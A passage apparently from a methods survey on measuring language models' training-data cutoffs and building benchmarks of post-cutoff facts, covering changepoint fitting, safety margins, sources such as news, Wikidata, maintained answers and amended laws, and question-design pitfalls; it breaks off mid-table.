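*LLMLagBench* gives a refusal the same score as a wrong answer, so a model that declines questions about recent events scores low whether or not it knows the answers. Claude Sonnet 4 declined 95% of the questions after its last changepoint. It may have lacked the facts, or Anthropic may have trained it to decline questions about events after a certain date.

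GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024 with a declared cutoff of October 2023, shows how hard it is to tell whether a model lacks a fact or declines to give it. Its average on the leaderboard fell from 0.97 for October 2023 to 0.07 for November. When Paleka and colleagues asked it when President Biden met Xi Jinping in 2023, it replied that it had no record of a meeting. When they told it in its instructions that its cutoff was November 2023, it gave the correct date, 15 November. They acknowledge that it could have guessed, because the press was already discussing a November visit.

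Li and colleagues tested five models on the same 1,800 questions with and without the option to answer "I don't know" (IDK). When GPT-6 Astra had to choose one of four options, it got 53.8% right. If it guessed at random whenever it didn't know, it knew about 38% of the answers. With IDK allowed, it abstained 96.4% of the time and got only 3.5% of all questions right, although 98.4% of the answers it gave were correct. Its score with IDK allowed therefore mostly reflects its caution. To find a model's cutoff, it is safer to require an answer and correct for guessing.

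### FinCutBench's monthly profiles

FinCutBench contains 200 four-option questions for every month from January 2023 to September 2026, or 9,000 in all. Half are in Chinese about the Chinese market, and half are in English about the US market. The questions cover four subjects equally: economic policy and statistics, industries, market movements, and the prices of individual assets. One question asks on which day of August 2024 the S&P 500 share index closed lowest. Li and colleagues assign each fact to the month it became public, so a question about July's inflation belongs to August. Every month has the same mix of subjects, languages and sources, so that differences in a model's accuracy between months don't come from differences in the mix.

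A model answers each question three times without search, and the monthly averages form its profile.

1. **Test for a decline.** The first window covers the model's release month and the 12 months before it. The method splits the window at every point that leaves at least two months on each side. At one or more of these splits, accuracy in the earlier part must be significantly higher than both the 25% chance level and accuracy in the later part. The test limits false alarms to 5% for each model, after allowing for the many splits and windows it tries. With 13 months of data and a split near the middle, accuracy has to fall by about seven points.
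2. **Fit a curve.** The curve has a high plateau, a straight slope and a low plateau. If S is the last month of the high plateau and B the first month of the low one, accuracy in a month t between them is: low + (high − low) × (B − t) / (B − S). The method tries every allowed pair of months and keeps the one with the smallest squared error.
3. **Check the dates.** The method fits the curve again, with a low plateau of at least three months instead of two. S and B may each move by at most one month. If they move further, or if the first step found no decline, the method adds six earlier months to the window and starts again.
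4. **Resample.** The method draws a new set of questions at random from each month's set, allowing repeats, and runs the whole procedure again. It does this 1,000 times and reports how often it finds a date, along with the range that contains the middle 90% of the dates.

In the ten-month example, the best fit puts S at month 5 and B at month 7. The plateaus are at 70.6% and 30.4%, so the curve passes through 50.5% in month 6, where the observed accuracy was 52%. The squared error is 10.5, compared with 152 for the next best pair, months 5 and 8. Months 5 and 7 are still the best fit when the low plateau has to last three months. PELT treated month 6 as a separate segment, but this fit puts it in the middle of a slope, which is a more natural description of a model trained on some of that month's news.

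### Declared and measured dates compared

| Model | Declared cutoff | First month at the low level | Middle 90% of resampled dates | Resamples that gave a date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 30 April 2026 | June 2026 | June 2026 | 100% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 16 February 2026 | June 2026 | March to June 2026 | 90.2% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | February 2025 | February 2025 | July 2024 to April 2025 | 89.6% |
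| Claude Haiku 5.5 | June 2026 | June 2026 | March to July 2026 | 99.6% |

The Claude dates match exactly and the OpenAI dates seem two and four months too early, but the columns measure slightly different things. A declared cutoff is the end of the period the model knows about, while FinCutBench reports the first month in which accuracy is at the low level. Astra's real discrepancy is therefore about one month, May 2026. Haiku 4.5's accuracy fell from 37.0% on facts from January 2025 to 27.2% for February, so it knew little about February, which Anthropic gives as the end of its reliable knowledge.

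The declines are also gradual. Sol's accuracy stayed high until November 2025 and reached its low level seven months later, while Haiku 5.5's stayed high until October 2025 and took eight months. Sol's declared date falls partway through its decline. The questions probably did not get much harder over time, since the accuracy of four older models on them fell by less than five points.

The estimated date is more precise for models that knew more to begin with. Astra's accuracy fell by about 50 points between the first and last four months of its window, and every resample put the date within a month of June. Haiku 4.5's accuracy was never far above chance, so a different sample of questions can move its date by months. For the smallest model, Qwen3.5-4B, with about four billion parameters, the method found no decline between January 2023 and March 2026, and only 7.2% of resamples gave a date.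 The model probably recalled too few of these facts for a decline to be detectable, so the result gives no information about when its training data ended. *LLMLagBench* had the same problem with Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, which averaged 0.04 out of 2 over the whole period.

Cutoffs also vary by subject. Haiku 5.5's accuracy reached its low level in March 2026 on market movements, in June on industries and in August on economic policy and statistics. August was the latest month the method could return, so the true date for economic policy and statistics could be later. Accuracy on the prices of individual assets showed no significant decline. Cutoffs can differ even more between benchmarks. Llama 3.3 70B's measured cutoff was mid-2021 on Qian and colleagues' financial questions and September 2023 on *LLMLagBench*'s news questions. A tester should therefore measure the cutoff with questions like those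 in the planned test.

### Choosing a safety margin

A model may still know some facts from after its measured cutoff, because the low level is an average and can lie above chance. Paleka and colleagues recommend leaving a gap of a few months after the stated cutoff. They also note that a model's release date is a strict upper limit, as long as the developer does not change the model afterwards. Combining this advice with the measurements above gives a workable rule:

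- Take the latest of these dates: the end of the resampled range, the measured cutoff for any subject in the test, and any date that the developer gives for training data.
- Skip the next three months and start collecting emerging facts in the month after that.
- If the release date comes first, start there instead.

For GPT-OSS-120B, the latest date is the declared one, July 2024, so emerging facts can start in November 2024. This gives the tester nine more months of events than waiting for the model's release in August 2025 would. For GPT-6 Astra, the latest date is 6 August 2026. Three months later is 6 November, which is after the model's release on 3 September, so the release date applies. The World Cup final on 19 July is therefore too early to be a safe emerging fact for Astra. Developers now release models sooner after the cutoff, so the release date will often apply.

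Facts from after a model's release date are sure to be new to it only if the model stays the same and receives no newer information with the question. A company can update a hosted model without changing its name, so testers should record the exact version and the date of the test. They should also leave out the system prompt, the developer's standing instructions to the model. Paleka and colleagues cite a report that the system prompt for Anthropic's Claude app mentioned Donald Trump's January 2025 inauguration, although the model's own cutoff was November 2024.

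The old facts need a margin too. They should come from the months on the high plateau, because a model has only partial knowledge of the months on the slope. In the ten-month example, old facts would come from months 1 to 5 and emerging facts from month 11 onwards. For Haiku 5.5, old facts should be ones that became public no later than October 2025, even though its declared cutoff is June 2026.

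## Collecting facts that became public after the cutoff

Once testers have fixed a safe starting date, they need facts that became public after it. Researchers have found such facts in news reports, database changes and amended laws. Others write questions and keep the answers up to date, or make the facts up. The dates attached to real facts can mislead, because a news archive records when an article appeared and a database records when a fact took effect, but testers need to know when people could first read about the fact.

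### News reports

*RealTime QA* took its questions from the weekly news quizzes of CNN, USA Today and The Week. From June 2022, the researchers posted about 30 multiple-choice questions every Saturday, and anyone could enter a system until the next set appeared. The researchers got 96.7% of a sample of 300 questions right using Google. In the first year, which produced 1,470 questions, OpenAI's GPT-3 got 44.9% right without being given any documents. When it had to write the answer instead of choosing one, its answer matched the reference answer 15.3% of the time.

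About 12% of the questions could be answered without recent news. In the week when Microsoft retired its Internet Explorer browser, for example, a quiz asked what year the browser had first appeared. The researchers kept such questions because people do ask them. These questions explain only part of GPT-3's score. If it had answered all of them correctly and guessed at random among four options on the rest, it would have scored about 34%. The other eleven points probably came from options that a model could rule out using general knowledge. When the researchers replaced one option in each question with "none of the above", the score fell to 34.1%.

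*StreamingQA* (Liška, Kočiský and colleagues, 2022) is based on an archive of about 11 million English news articles published between 2007 and 2020. Each question has the date of the article containing the answer and a later date on which someone might plausibly ask it. People wrote about 8,800 of the test questions and a language model wrote about 28,000, all with question dates in 2020. Roughly half are "recent" questions, based on an article from the month before the question date, such as what Donald Trump called his plan to speed up a COVID-19 vaccine (Operation Warp Speed). The others are based on articles from any time since 2007.

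The archive let them control which news a model was trained on. They trained one model on the news up to the end of 2019 and another of the same design on the news up to the end of 2020. On the recent questions written by the language model, the first matched a reference answer exactly 7.4% of the time and the second 11.8%. On the older questions, the scores were 7.5% and 6.4%. The extra year of news helped only with questions about that year, which is good evidence that the post-cutoff gap here came from missing knowledge. The scores are low because the models were small, with 448 million parameters each. The first model's 7.4% also shows that a model can get some recent questions right without being trained on the news they came from, by guessing or because a new article repeated an old fact.

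Neither set is newer than current models' training data. *StreamingQA* ends in 2020, and *RealTime QA* stopped adding questions in January 2024, according to *UnSeenTimeQA* (Uddin, Saeidi and colleagues, 2024). Uddin and colleagues took 150 questions, with answers as of 2023, from each of three sets, including *RealTime QA*. They gave the questions, without any documents, to two versions of GPT-4 with cutoffs in September 2021 and December 2023. The newer version answered 2 to 2.8 times as many correctly as the older one. The later cutoff is the obvious explanation, though the newer version may have improved in other ways too.

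Anyone can extend a news-based question set to test a newer model. *NeoQA* (2025) did this by collecting 660 more questions, dated January to September 2024, from the same quiz sites. Every model's accuracy declined over time. The paper attributes most of the decline to missing knowledge, but notes that the later questions may differ in other ways.

News reports are plentiful, cover both new and changed facts, and work well with automatic tools such as *OKBench*. However, recent text can contain old facts, as in the Internet Explorer question.

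### Changes in a knowledge base

Wu, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *AntiLeakBench*, try to avoid this problem by looking for facts that have changed, using Wikidata, the public database behind PopQA. Many of its triples also carry a start date and an end date. The method needs no human labour once someone has chosen the relations and written a question template for each:

1. Software groups all triples that share a subject and a relation, such as every team that Lionel Messi has played for, and sorts each group by start date.
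2. It picks out groups in which the answer changes after the model's cutoff. Messi's team changes from Paris Saint-Germain to Inter Miami, so Inter Miami becomes the correct answer and the software stores Paris Saint-Germain as the outdated one. It drops cases in which the answer ends up the same as before, as when a player returns to his old club.
3. It searches the revision history of the Wikipedia article on the subject or the answer, depending on the relation, for a version saved after the start date. If the article's summary names both the subject and the answer, that version becomes the supporting text.
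4. It fills in the template, which gives "What sports team is Lionel Andrés Messi a member of?", and accepts any name that Wikidata lists for the club.

The software can also chain facts, as in a question about the spouse of the president of Finland. Each multiple-choice question offers the correct answer, the outdated answer, an unrelated answer from another question, and "Unknown". The unrelated option in the Messi question is "Prime Minister of Romania", so a model that rules it out is left with the two clubs and "Unknown".

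Three graduate students checked 200 of the questions and judged about 97% of the answers correct. Wu and colleagues then tested 12 models, including GPT-4o and several versions of Llama. For five models with cutoffs around September 2022, they used facts that changed during 2022. For the other seven, most with cutoffs in late 2023, they used facts that changed between May 2023 and August 2024. They split each period into intervals of two or three months and compared accuracy before and after the cutoff.

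Most models did worse after their cutoffs. Vicuna, an open model with seven billion parameters, began to decline around September 2022, while GPT-4o-mini stayed level until its declared cutoff of October 2023 and then fell. Mistral-Nemo chose the correct option 91.0% of the time at first and 85.5% later, while its share of outdated choices rose from 6.4% to 13.3%. Some models began to decline before their cutoffs, which Wu and colleagues attribute to thin coverage of the last months in the training text. Some cutoff dates are also uncertain because the researchers had to estimate them for three of the 12 models.

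In all these tests, the models received the Wikipedia article containing the answer and were told to rely on it. The drop therefore shows that models read a text somewhat less reliably when it contradicts what they learned in training, or when memory can't help them. Mistral-Nemo's correct choices fell by 5.5 points while its outdated choices rose by 6.9, so a shift to outdated answers can account for the whole loss. Measuring the post-cutoff gap in memory would require asking the same questions without the articles.

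Wu and colleagues call their questions "strictly contamination-free" because each fact took effect after the cutoff, but a fact can become public before it takes effect. Messi told Spanish newspapers on 7 June 2023 that he was going to Inter Miami, and the club announced his signing on 15 July. If Wikidata dates his membership from the signing, the software will treat the move as newer than training data that ends on 30 June, although that data could include three weeks of coverage of it. Elections cause the same problem. Alexander Stubb won the Finnish presidency on 11 February 2024 and took office on 1 March, so a model with a cutoff between those dates could answer the question about the president's spouse from its training data.

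The claim that the supporting article is new has a similar weakness. A new version may differ from the old one by a single sentence, and the rest of the article may have been in the model's training data. Some chained questions are also easy to guess. One asks for the nationality of the head coach of an American football player's team, and the answer is the United States.

Wikidata's dates may contain errors too. Chen, Wang and Wang (2021), in *A Dataset for Answering Time-Sensitive Questions*, built TimeQA from dated Wikidata facts and paid people to check them against Wikipedia. These workers revised about 41.6% of the dated entries. Many revisions corrected mistakes by the software that matched entries to articles, so this figure is not an error rate for Wikidata. Still, it is a reason to check a sample of start dates by hand, which the graduate students did not do. Chen, Wang and Wang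 also found that a few relations, such as which team someone plays for, made up most of the data, so they cut those back.

The software could date facts better using the saved versions the method already relies on. It could find the earliest version that names the new club and use its date as the day the fact became public, instead of taking a version saved after the start date. Rumours may still appear earlier, so the three-month margin remains useful. With that correction, Wikidata is a good source of changed facts because it makes them easy to find in many languages and keeps the old answer for comparison.

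### Questions with maintained answers

A tester can also keep the questions fixed and update the answers. FreshQA, the question set from *FreshLLMs*, contains 600 questions that researchers and freelancers wrote to resemble web searches. Its builders committed to checking the answers every week, and left out questions whose answers change more often than that. The questions fall into four categories, with 125 of each in the original test set:

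- **Never-changing**, such as what breed of dog Queen Elizabeth II was famous for keeping.
- **Slow-changing**, where the answer typically lasts several years, such as how many models of car Tesla sells.
- **Fast-changing**, where the answer typically changes within a year, such as Brad Pitt's most recent film.
- **False-premise**, where the question assumes something untrue, such as in which round Novak Djokovic lost at the 2022 Australian Open. He was not allowed to play, and a model has to point this out to get credit.

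The researchers scored replies in two ways. Under relaxed scoring, only the main answer has to be right. Under strict scoring, a reply counts as wrong if it contains any false or outdated claim. The table shows the percentage of correct replies without search.

| Model and date of test | Scoring | Never-changing | Slow-changing | Fast-changing | False-premise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, 2023 | strict | 58.7 | 15.2 | 4.0 | 25.8 |
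| GPT-4, 2023 | strict | 64.3 | 4.0 | 12.0 | 33.9 |
| GPT-4, February 2024 | relaxed | 92.7 | 65.6 | 26.0 | 68.5 |
| Mixtral 8x7B, February 2024 | relaxed | 62.9 | 31.2 | 17.3 | 46.0 |
| Llama 2 70B, February 2024 | relaxed | 62.9 | 32.0 | 12.6 | 40.3 |

GPT-4's rise between the two tests doesn't show how much it improved, because the scoring rule was different, the researchers had updated the answers, and the later version of GPT-4 had a newer cutoff. Within each row, the models were much better on never-changing questions than on fast-changing ones. GPT-4's caution explains some of its low scores in 2023, when it declined to answer 60% of the fast-changing questions, compared with 16% for ChatGPT.

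The categories describe how time-sensitive a question is, so a tester can't use them to separate old facts from emerging ones. One never-changing question asks whether Virginia Woolf's *To the Lighthouse* has entered the public domain in the United States, which it did in 2023, after GPT-3.5's cutoff. Conversely, a model trained in 2020 could still be right a few years later if it named *Succession* as the latest winner of the Emmy for best drama, because the series won in 2020 and again afterwards.

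*FreshLLMs* also reports results by the date of the knowledge required. In February 2024, GPT-4 got 65.7% of the questions about earlier years right and 30.6% of those that depended on facts from 2024. The second figure is high for a model with a declared cutoff of April 2023, which may partly be because some answers, like *Succession*, were the same as in earlier years. Judging by the percentages, the 2024 group had only about 49 questions, too few for a precise score.

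Piryani and colleagues sort questions into their twelve classes and also label each one as stationary or non-stationary. The answer to a stationary question changes at a steady rate, while the rate for a non-stationary one depends on circumstances. The US inflation rate, for example, may need more frequent checks during an economic crisis. About 28% of their questions are non-stationary. A tester could check stationary answers on a fixed schedule and the others whenever a relevant event is under way.

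The labels are estimates, since Llama 3.3 classified each question 13 times and the most frequent class became the label. Six graduate students labelled a sample of 240 questions, and their judgements agreed with Llama's in 76% of cases, or 81% when neighbouring classes counted as agreement.

Maintained questions suit studies that follow models over several years, because every model answers the same questions. They also take the most work, since people have to keep checking the answers, and an answer may go out of date between checks. The questions are also public, so they may end up in training data. For a single comparison of old and new facts, FreshQA is most useful after the tester sorts its questions by when the current answer became public.

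### Amended laws

Every change to legislation has an exact wording and date. Prior, Schultz and Grabmair (2026) used such changes to test models on German law in *Asking For An Old Friend*. They collected old and new versions of provisions from six statutes, including the civil code and the income tax act. Their software picked a provision that had changed after 1 November 2024, paired it with its previous version, and had a language model judge whether the change affected anyone's rights, duties, deadlines or the like. If it did, the model wrote a short legal case, dated after the change, in which the new version leads to a different result.

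In one such case, a tenant objects to a notice of termination by email on 20 February 2025. German law required a signed letter before 1 January 2025 but has accepted email since then, so the objection is valid. A model whose training data includes only the old rule will conclude that it is invalid.

Two senior law students and a lawyer reviewed all 697 questions and kept 312, of which 115 concern changes after the cutoff. They rejected questions when the amendment had only changed the wording, when the old and new versions led to the same result, when a question combined several issues, or when the answer contained legal errors. The 55% rejection rate suggests that software alone cannot yet reliably find meaningful changes in the law.

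Without search, OpenAI's GPT-5.1 reached the right conclusion on 40.0% of the 115 questions and Claude Sonnet 3.7 on 24.3%. Neither model's legal reasoning earned full marks on any question. Prior and colleagues explain that the models got some conclusions right because many cases ask whether something was lawful, so guessing would be right half the time. But both scores are below half, which is consistent with the models applying the old law, since the researchers chose cases in which the old law gives the wrong answer. The researchers also instructed the models to answer only from the legal texts provided and to decline if these were insufficient, but provided no texts in this part of the test. This may also have lowered the scores. Claude declined 22 times.

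Laws are public before they take effect, often months before. The Bundestag, Germany's parliament, passed the act with the new rule on tenants' objections in September 2024, before the study's cutoff. A model could therefore have read about the change, as with Messi's transfer. Testers should date a legal change from when the bill became public, which may be well before the vote, and leave out any change whose bill was public before the cutoff. This will further reduce the number of usable changes, which is already small. Prior and colleagues found too few changes after November 2024 to build harder questions that combine several provisions.

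### Invented facts

Uddin and colleagues suspected that models answered existing questions about dates from memory, so they used invented facts, which cannot be in an existing model's training data. They tested GPT-4 on questions from three older sets, including TimeQA, that test whether a model can work out from a text who held a post or played for a team at a given time. GPT-4 got 33% to 44% right without the texts, depending on the type of question, and 54% to 80% with them. So a substantial part of a model's score on such questions may come from memory instead of reading.

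Uddin and colleagues also replaced the names in both the texts and the questions with names the model had not seen in that context, which reduced GPT-4's scores to between 32% and 46%. They interpret the fall as further evidence of memorisation. Inconsistencies introduced by replacing the names could also explain it, though they checked examples by hand and judged such cases negligible.

Their own benchmark describes packages that trucks and aeroplanes move between numbered locations. Each of the ten scenarios has 25 to 33 events, and the model must work out where a package is at a given time. GPT-4o got 93.7% right when the text gave the start and end of each event, but 42.9% when it gave only durations and some events overlapped. These questions test reasoning about time well, and software can generate new ones whenever needed. But they can't measure a post-cutoff gap in closed-book memory,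 because nobody could know where a package is without reading the scenario.

Kirchenbauer, Mongkolsupawan and colleagues (2025) built *FictionalQA* from invented events described in the style of ordinary web text. They used GPT-4o to create 100 events, such as the launch of AI-driven ice cream carts, and to describe each one in news stories, blog posts, encyclopaedia entries, social media posts and company documents. GPT-4o also wrote questions about the events. To check that the questions required the documents, they had GPT-4o try each one with and without the source. For their multiple-choice tests, they kept only questions that it could not answer without the source.

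Even so, Llama 3.1 with eight billion parameters answered about 31% of the four-option questions correctly before it had seen any of the documents, compared with 25% by chance. Many questions had options that were easy to rule out. For instance, one question about who discovered a phenomenon offered "tie" and "Western and Eastern" alongside a person's name.

The researchers then trained the model further on documents about two thirds of the events. Its accuracy on questions about those events rose from 31.9% to 45.3%. On questions about the remaining events, which it had never read about, accuracy rose nearly as much, from 30.5% to 43.4%. Kirchenbauer and colleagues conclude that the model mostly learned general patterns in the invented texts, such as which kinds of answers tend to be right, and that the documents about different events may overlap more than they intended. A tester who had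 looked only at the first group would have concluded that the model had learned many facts.

Invented facts therefore show how well a model can do on a set of questions without knowing any of the answers, which makes them a useful control for questions about real events. They can't replace those questions, because an invented event has no popularity to match against that of older facts, and real news is connected to earlier events in ways that help or mislead a model. Once published, invented facts can also end up in the training data of later models, so testers need to keep generating new ones.

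### Changed facts and new facts

Among the sources of emerging facts, Wikidata changes and amended laws supply changed facts, news supplies both changed and new facts, and inventions almost always supply new facts. A model's outdated answers about changed facts affect its score independently of how many emerging facts it knows.

Suppose a test has 100 four-option questions and the model knows none of the answers. It guesses on questions about new facts and gets about 25% of them right. On questions about changed facts, it always chooses the outdated option and gets none right. If 80 questions are about changed facts and 20 are about new ones, it scores about 5%. If the proportions are reversed, it scores about 20%. The usual correction for guessing assumes that a model without knowledge picks at random, so it would turn the 5% score into a negative estimate of the model's knowledge.

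On open-ended questions, a model may confidently give the old answer when a fact has changed but abstain when asked about a new fact. A tester who has recorded the old answer can count this error separately from other wrong answers and abstentions.

The distinction between changed and new facts also matters in open-book tests. When a fact has changed, the model has to answer from the document even if it learned an older answer in training, a conflict that doesn't arise with a new fact. In *RealTime QA*, GPT-3 tended to return outdated answers when the documents it received did not contain enough information. Liška and colleagues left conflicts between documents and a model's memory to future work, giving the number of seasons of *Game of Thrones* as an example of an answer that changes over time.

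Many events provide questions about both changed and new facts. For example, "Which club does Messi play for?" is about a changed fact, while "In which minute did Messi score his first goal for Inter Miami?" is about a new one. Taking both from the same event keeps the date and the popularity of the subject similar, though the second question is more specific and so harder to guess. The tester should record each question's current answer, any earlier answers, and the date the current answer became public. Accuracy on changed and new facts should be reported separately.

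## Writing questions that older knowledge cannot answer

Recent articles contain many old facts because reporters add background. When the boxer George Foreman died in March 2025, articles about him also gave his date of birth, and software that writes questions from each day's news produced "When was George Foreman born?". The answer, 10 January 1949, had been public for decades. His date of death, which *LLMLagBench* asks for, was a new fact. Testers need a way to identify questions about old facts, as well as questions about new facts that a model can answer by inference.

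### How OKBench writes questions

The question about Foreman's birth comes from *OKBench*, whose software can turn any day's news into a test in four steps:

1. **Collection.** It gathers articles from the past 24 hours from the feeds of 29 news outlets, including CNN, Al Jazeera and TechCrunch.
2. **Writing.** OpenAI's GPT-4.1 writes five four-option questions about each article. Its instructions require an answer copied word for word from the article and wrong options of the same type, at least one of them close to the right answer. The question must be impossible to answer without the article.
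3. **Validation.** GPT-4.1 then checks each question and rejects it if it mentions "the article", leaves the date unclear, or refers vaguely to a person, organisation or event.
4. **Versioning.** Each set receives a signature with the model's name and settings, the date and time, and a random identifier, so that other researchers can cite and reuse exactly the same questions.

The set for 22 March 2025 contains 2,350 questions. Writing them cost $2.48 and validating them cost $1.73, or $4.21 in total.

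The validation step does not test whether a fact is new, and GPT-4.1 cannot check the answer against the article because it sees only the question and its options. The researchers therefore asked four doctoral students in computer science to judge a sample of 200 questions from July 2025. Each student took 60, with some overlap. About 92% of their judgements rated a question clear, but only 66% rated it both clear and new. One student rejected four of 60 questions as old, while another rejected 26. One of the students pointed out that a bill may be public for two months before any newspaper covers it.

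In a separate check of the answers, four students tried 25 questions each before reading the articles and got 10 of the 100 right. After reading, they chose the expected answer every time. The researchers took the low first score as confirmation that prior knowledge was not enough to answer the questions, but a language model has read far more than any student and might know answers that the students did not.

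### Accuracy with and without the article

*OKBench* tested models on the March questions in three ways: with no article, with three articles from the day's news, and with the source article. A search program called BM25 picked the three articles by ranking the day's news by the words each article shared with the question. The table also gives scores on MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult academic questions, as a measure of older knowledge. All figures are percentages.

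| Model | MMLU-Pro | No article | Three retrieved articles | Source article |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3, 1 billion parameters | 14.7 | 31.1 | 54.4 | 59.1 |
| Gemma 3, 4 billion | 43.6 | 44.2 | 90.7 | 94.1 |
| Gemma 3, 27 billion | 67.5 | 54.0 | 95.3 | 96.2 |
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion | 22.6 | 26.6 | 47.5 | 55.1 |
| Llama 3.3, 70 billion | 65.9 | 57.2 | 95.0 | 95.7 |

The models with four billion parameters or more answered nearly every question when given the source article, so most of the questions are clear and have the right answer marked. Retrieved articles helped almost as much, even though they included the source for only 69% of the questions, probably because other outlets had reported many of the same facts.

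The scores without an article are much higher than they should be. GPT-4o, whose declared cutoff is October 2023, got 60.0% right on news from March 2025, where random guessing would give 25%. If a quarter of the questions were about old facts, roughly the share the students found in July, and GPT-4o knew all of them, random guessing on the rest would bring its score to about 44%. The other 16 points would then have to come from clues in the questions and informed guesses.

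Larger models probably scored higher without the article because they know more background to guess from. The researchers observe that size helped less on the news questions than on MMLU-Pro, where knowledge from training counts directly. Part of this difference arises because MMLU-Pro questions have up to ten options, so guessing gives about 10% and leaves more room for improvement. When scores are rescaled so that guessing is 0 and a perfect score is 100, the larger Llama model scored about 48 points higher than the smaller one on MMLU-Pro and 41 points higher on the news questions. For Gemma, the differences were 59 and 31 points, which support the researchers' observation much better.

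### The two-run check

A model that has not seen the source of an emerging fact can only guess, so it should answer about 25% of four-option questions correctly. With the source, it should answer nearly all of them correctly. Testers can therefore check their questions by running each one with and without the source. For a set of 200 sound questions, accuracy without the source should fall between about 19% and 31%. The *OKBench* questions pass the check with the source but fail the check without it.

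For a single question, the two runs have four possible outcomes:

| | Wrong without the source | Right without the source |
|---|---|---|
| **Right with the source** | Probably sound | Old fact, leaked answer or lucky guess |
| **Wrong with the source** | Unclear question or wrong answer key | Source does not support the answer key |

One model's correct answer is weak evidence that older knowledge can answer a question, because a guess among four options is right a quarter of the time. *HeurekaBench* (2026), a test for AI research assistants, drops a multiple-choice question only when GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 both get it right, which two random guessers would do once in 16 attempts. A tester could instead ask five models and drop a question if at least four are right, which would remove only 1.6% of sound questions. But if a clue raised each model's chance to 50%, this rule would remove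 the question only 19% of the time, so the tester also has to check the models' average score on the whole set. These figures assume that the models guess independently. Models trained on similar text often guess alike, so they would agree more often than these figures suggest.

The run without the source should require the model to answer every question, because abstentions can hide a leak. In *Confident Fools or Careful Searchers?*, GPT-5 mini without search chose "not enough information" for about half of 200 news questions and got 72% of the others right. Its overall score was 37%, which looks fairly close to chance. Random guesses on the questions it declined would have raised the score to about 49%.

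Models that screen the questions should not also take the test. The benchmark *RECON* (2026) removed 190 of its 1,604 questions because more than one of three screening models had answered them without the documents. *RECON* warns that this filtering makes those models' closed-book scores on the remaining questions too low. Suppose a model guesses on 100 sound questions and gets 25 right. If the tester removes those 25, the model scores zero on the rest, although its knowledge has not changed. The screening models should be strong enough to notice clues in the questions, and their training should have ended before the events in question.

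The two-run check can't detect an error in the source. In *Confident Fools or Careful Searchers?*, one question relies on a statement that the second season of the television series *Landman* began on "Sunday, November 18, 2025", but that date was a Tuesday. A model that read the statement would repeat the mistake and pass.

### Scheduled events and predictable outcomes

A model could answer "On what date did Spain and Argentina play the 2026 World Cup final?" from older knowledge, because the final's date, like its venue, had been public since 2024. *LLMLagBench* leaves out such questions. A tester could instead ask in which minute the winning goal was scored, which could not be known before the match.

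A question's inclusion in a test can also reveal its answer. Paleka and colleagues imagine a forecasting test that keeps only the questions written in 2021 whose outcome is now known. One is whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100. She would have turned 100 in April 2026, so if the question was settled before then, the answer must be no. They recommend keeping a question only if the tester could know its outcome by now whichever answer was correct.

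### Answers that have not changed

A question with a recent date can still have an old answer. Partly for this reason, checkers rejected an *OKBench* question from March 2025 about how many HPV strains the newer vaccines cover. The answer is nine, and US regulators approved a nine-strain vaccine in 2014. Question writers can avoid this problem by looking up the answer as of the model's cutoff and dropping the question if the answer was the same then, as Wu and colleagues' software does with facts from Wikidata.

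A test that keeps the same questions for years is weaker when their answers change slowly or not at all. In *LiveNewsBench*, Zhang, McKeown and Muresan (2026) tested models without internet access. Gemini 3 Pro correctly answered 46.8% of the 154 questions in FreshQA's fast-changing category, but only 20.5% of 200 questions that Zhang and colleagues had built from news of November and December 2025. They attribute the difference to FreshQA's fixed, simpler questions, whose answers often change slowly and predictably.

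An event can also continue a story that began before the cutoff. One *OKBench* question asks what percentage of GDP the British prime minister, Keir Starmer, had announced for defence as of 26 February 2025. The answer, 2.5%, was already a target in his party's 2024 manifesto. A better question would ask for the year when spending was to reach that level, which was the new part of his announcement. *WorldReasoner* (2026), a forecasting benchmark, excludes a question for a given model if the event began before that model's cutoff, because models with recent cutoffs would otherwise look artificially strong.

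### Clues in the wording

A question in *Confident Fools or Careful Searchers?* asks which precious metal fell by 3,900 rupees per 10 grams in New Delhi on 18 November 2025. Indian markets quote gold per 10 grams and silver per kilogram, so a model could guess gold from the unit. The tester could fix this by naming the metal and asking for the size of the fall.

The kind of event can also give away the answer. Zhang and colleagues asked which US agency had struck a Venezuelan dock allegedly used to load drug-smuggling boats. Several leading models correctly inferred that it was the CIA from the agency's history of covert operations abroad. A question that named the agency and asked for the date of the strike would be harder to answer by guessing.

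References to time should appear equally often in questions about old and new facts. In *Confident Fools or Careful Searchers?*, 117 of the 200 news questions contain a year or a word such as "recent", compared with one of the 200 general questions. A model can use such words to tell the two groups apart and decline to answer one of them. Testers should reword questions by hand where possible, because *Test of Time* (2025) found that having a model reword them can remove the drop in accuracy after the cutoff.

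### Implausible wrong options

The wrong options for Foreman's date of birth were in 1974, 2009 and 2011. Anyone who knows that he boxed Muhammad Ali in 1974 can rule out all three. If the question asked for the date of his death instead, four days in March 2025 would be plausible options. Each option that a model can rule out raises its chance of guessing correctly, from 25% with four plausible options to 33% with three and 50% with two.

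*Auditing MCQA Benchmarks through Probability Landscapes* (2026) cites a rule of thumb from exam design that each wrong option should attract about 5% of test-takers or more, unless the question is very easy. Testers can apply this rule to models by counting how often they choose each option without seeing the source. The form of the options also matters. For questions about videos, the instructions in *OmniReasoner* (2026) require all four options to have the same grammar and level of detail, and to be within 10 to 15% of each other in length. They also require that the right answer be neither the longest nor the shortest.

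Such patterns can be strong enough for a model to answer without seeing the question. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025) reports that a four-billion-parameter model trained to pick the right answer from the options alone reached 83% on the second version of TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions.

*BenchMarker* (2026) uses a similar test to find faulty questions. Three models see only the options, choose one, and then guess what the question was. If they choose correctly but guess a different question, the tool flags the options as containing a shortcut. If they reconstruct the question, they may know the answer. This test also works for popular facts, where the two-run check doesn't help because the model is supposed to answer without a source.

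### Famous wrong options

One *OKBench* question asks which member of Cambridge University's psychiatry department called for new dementia treatments. The answer is Ben Underwood, but the options include Marc Siegel, a doctor who appears regularly on Fox News. A model without this fact may choose the name that appeared most often in its training data. Question writers could avoid this by drawing the wrong options from other Cambridge psychiatrists who had about as many page views as Underwood before the cutoff.

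*Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options* (Abdallah, Ali and colleagues, 2026) tested how strong this preference is. GPT-4o proposed 20 wrong answers to each of 12,210 existing questions, and Wikipedia page views gave the popularity of each answer. The researchers then made six versions of every question with different options. The table gives accuracy for three of these versions on 874 questions that require combining several facts.

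| Model | Random wrong options | All wrong options more popular than the answer | All wrong options less popular than the answer |
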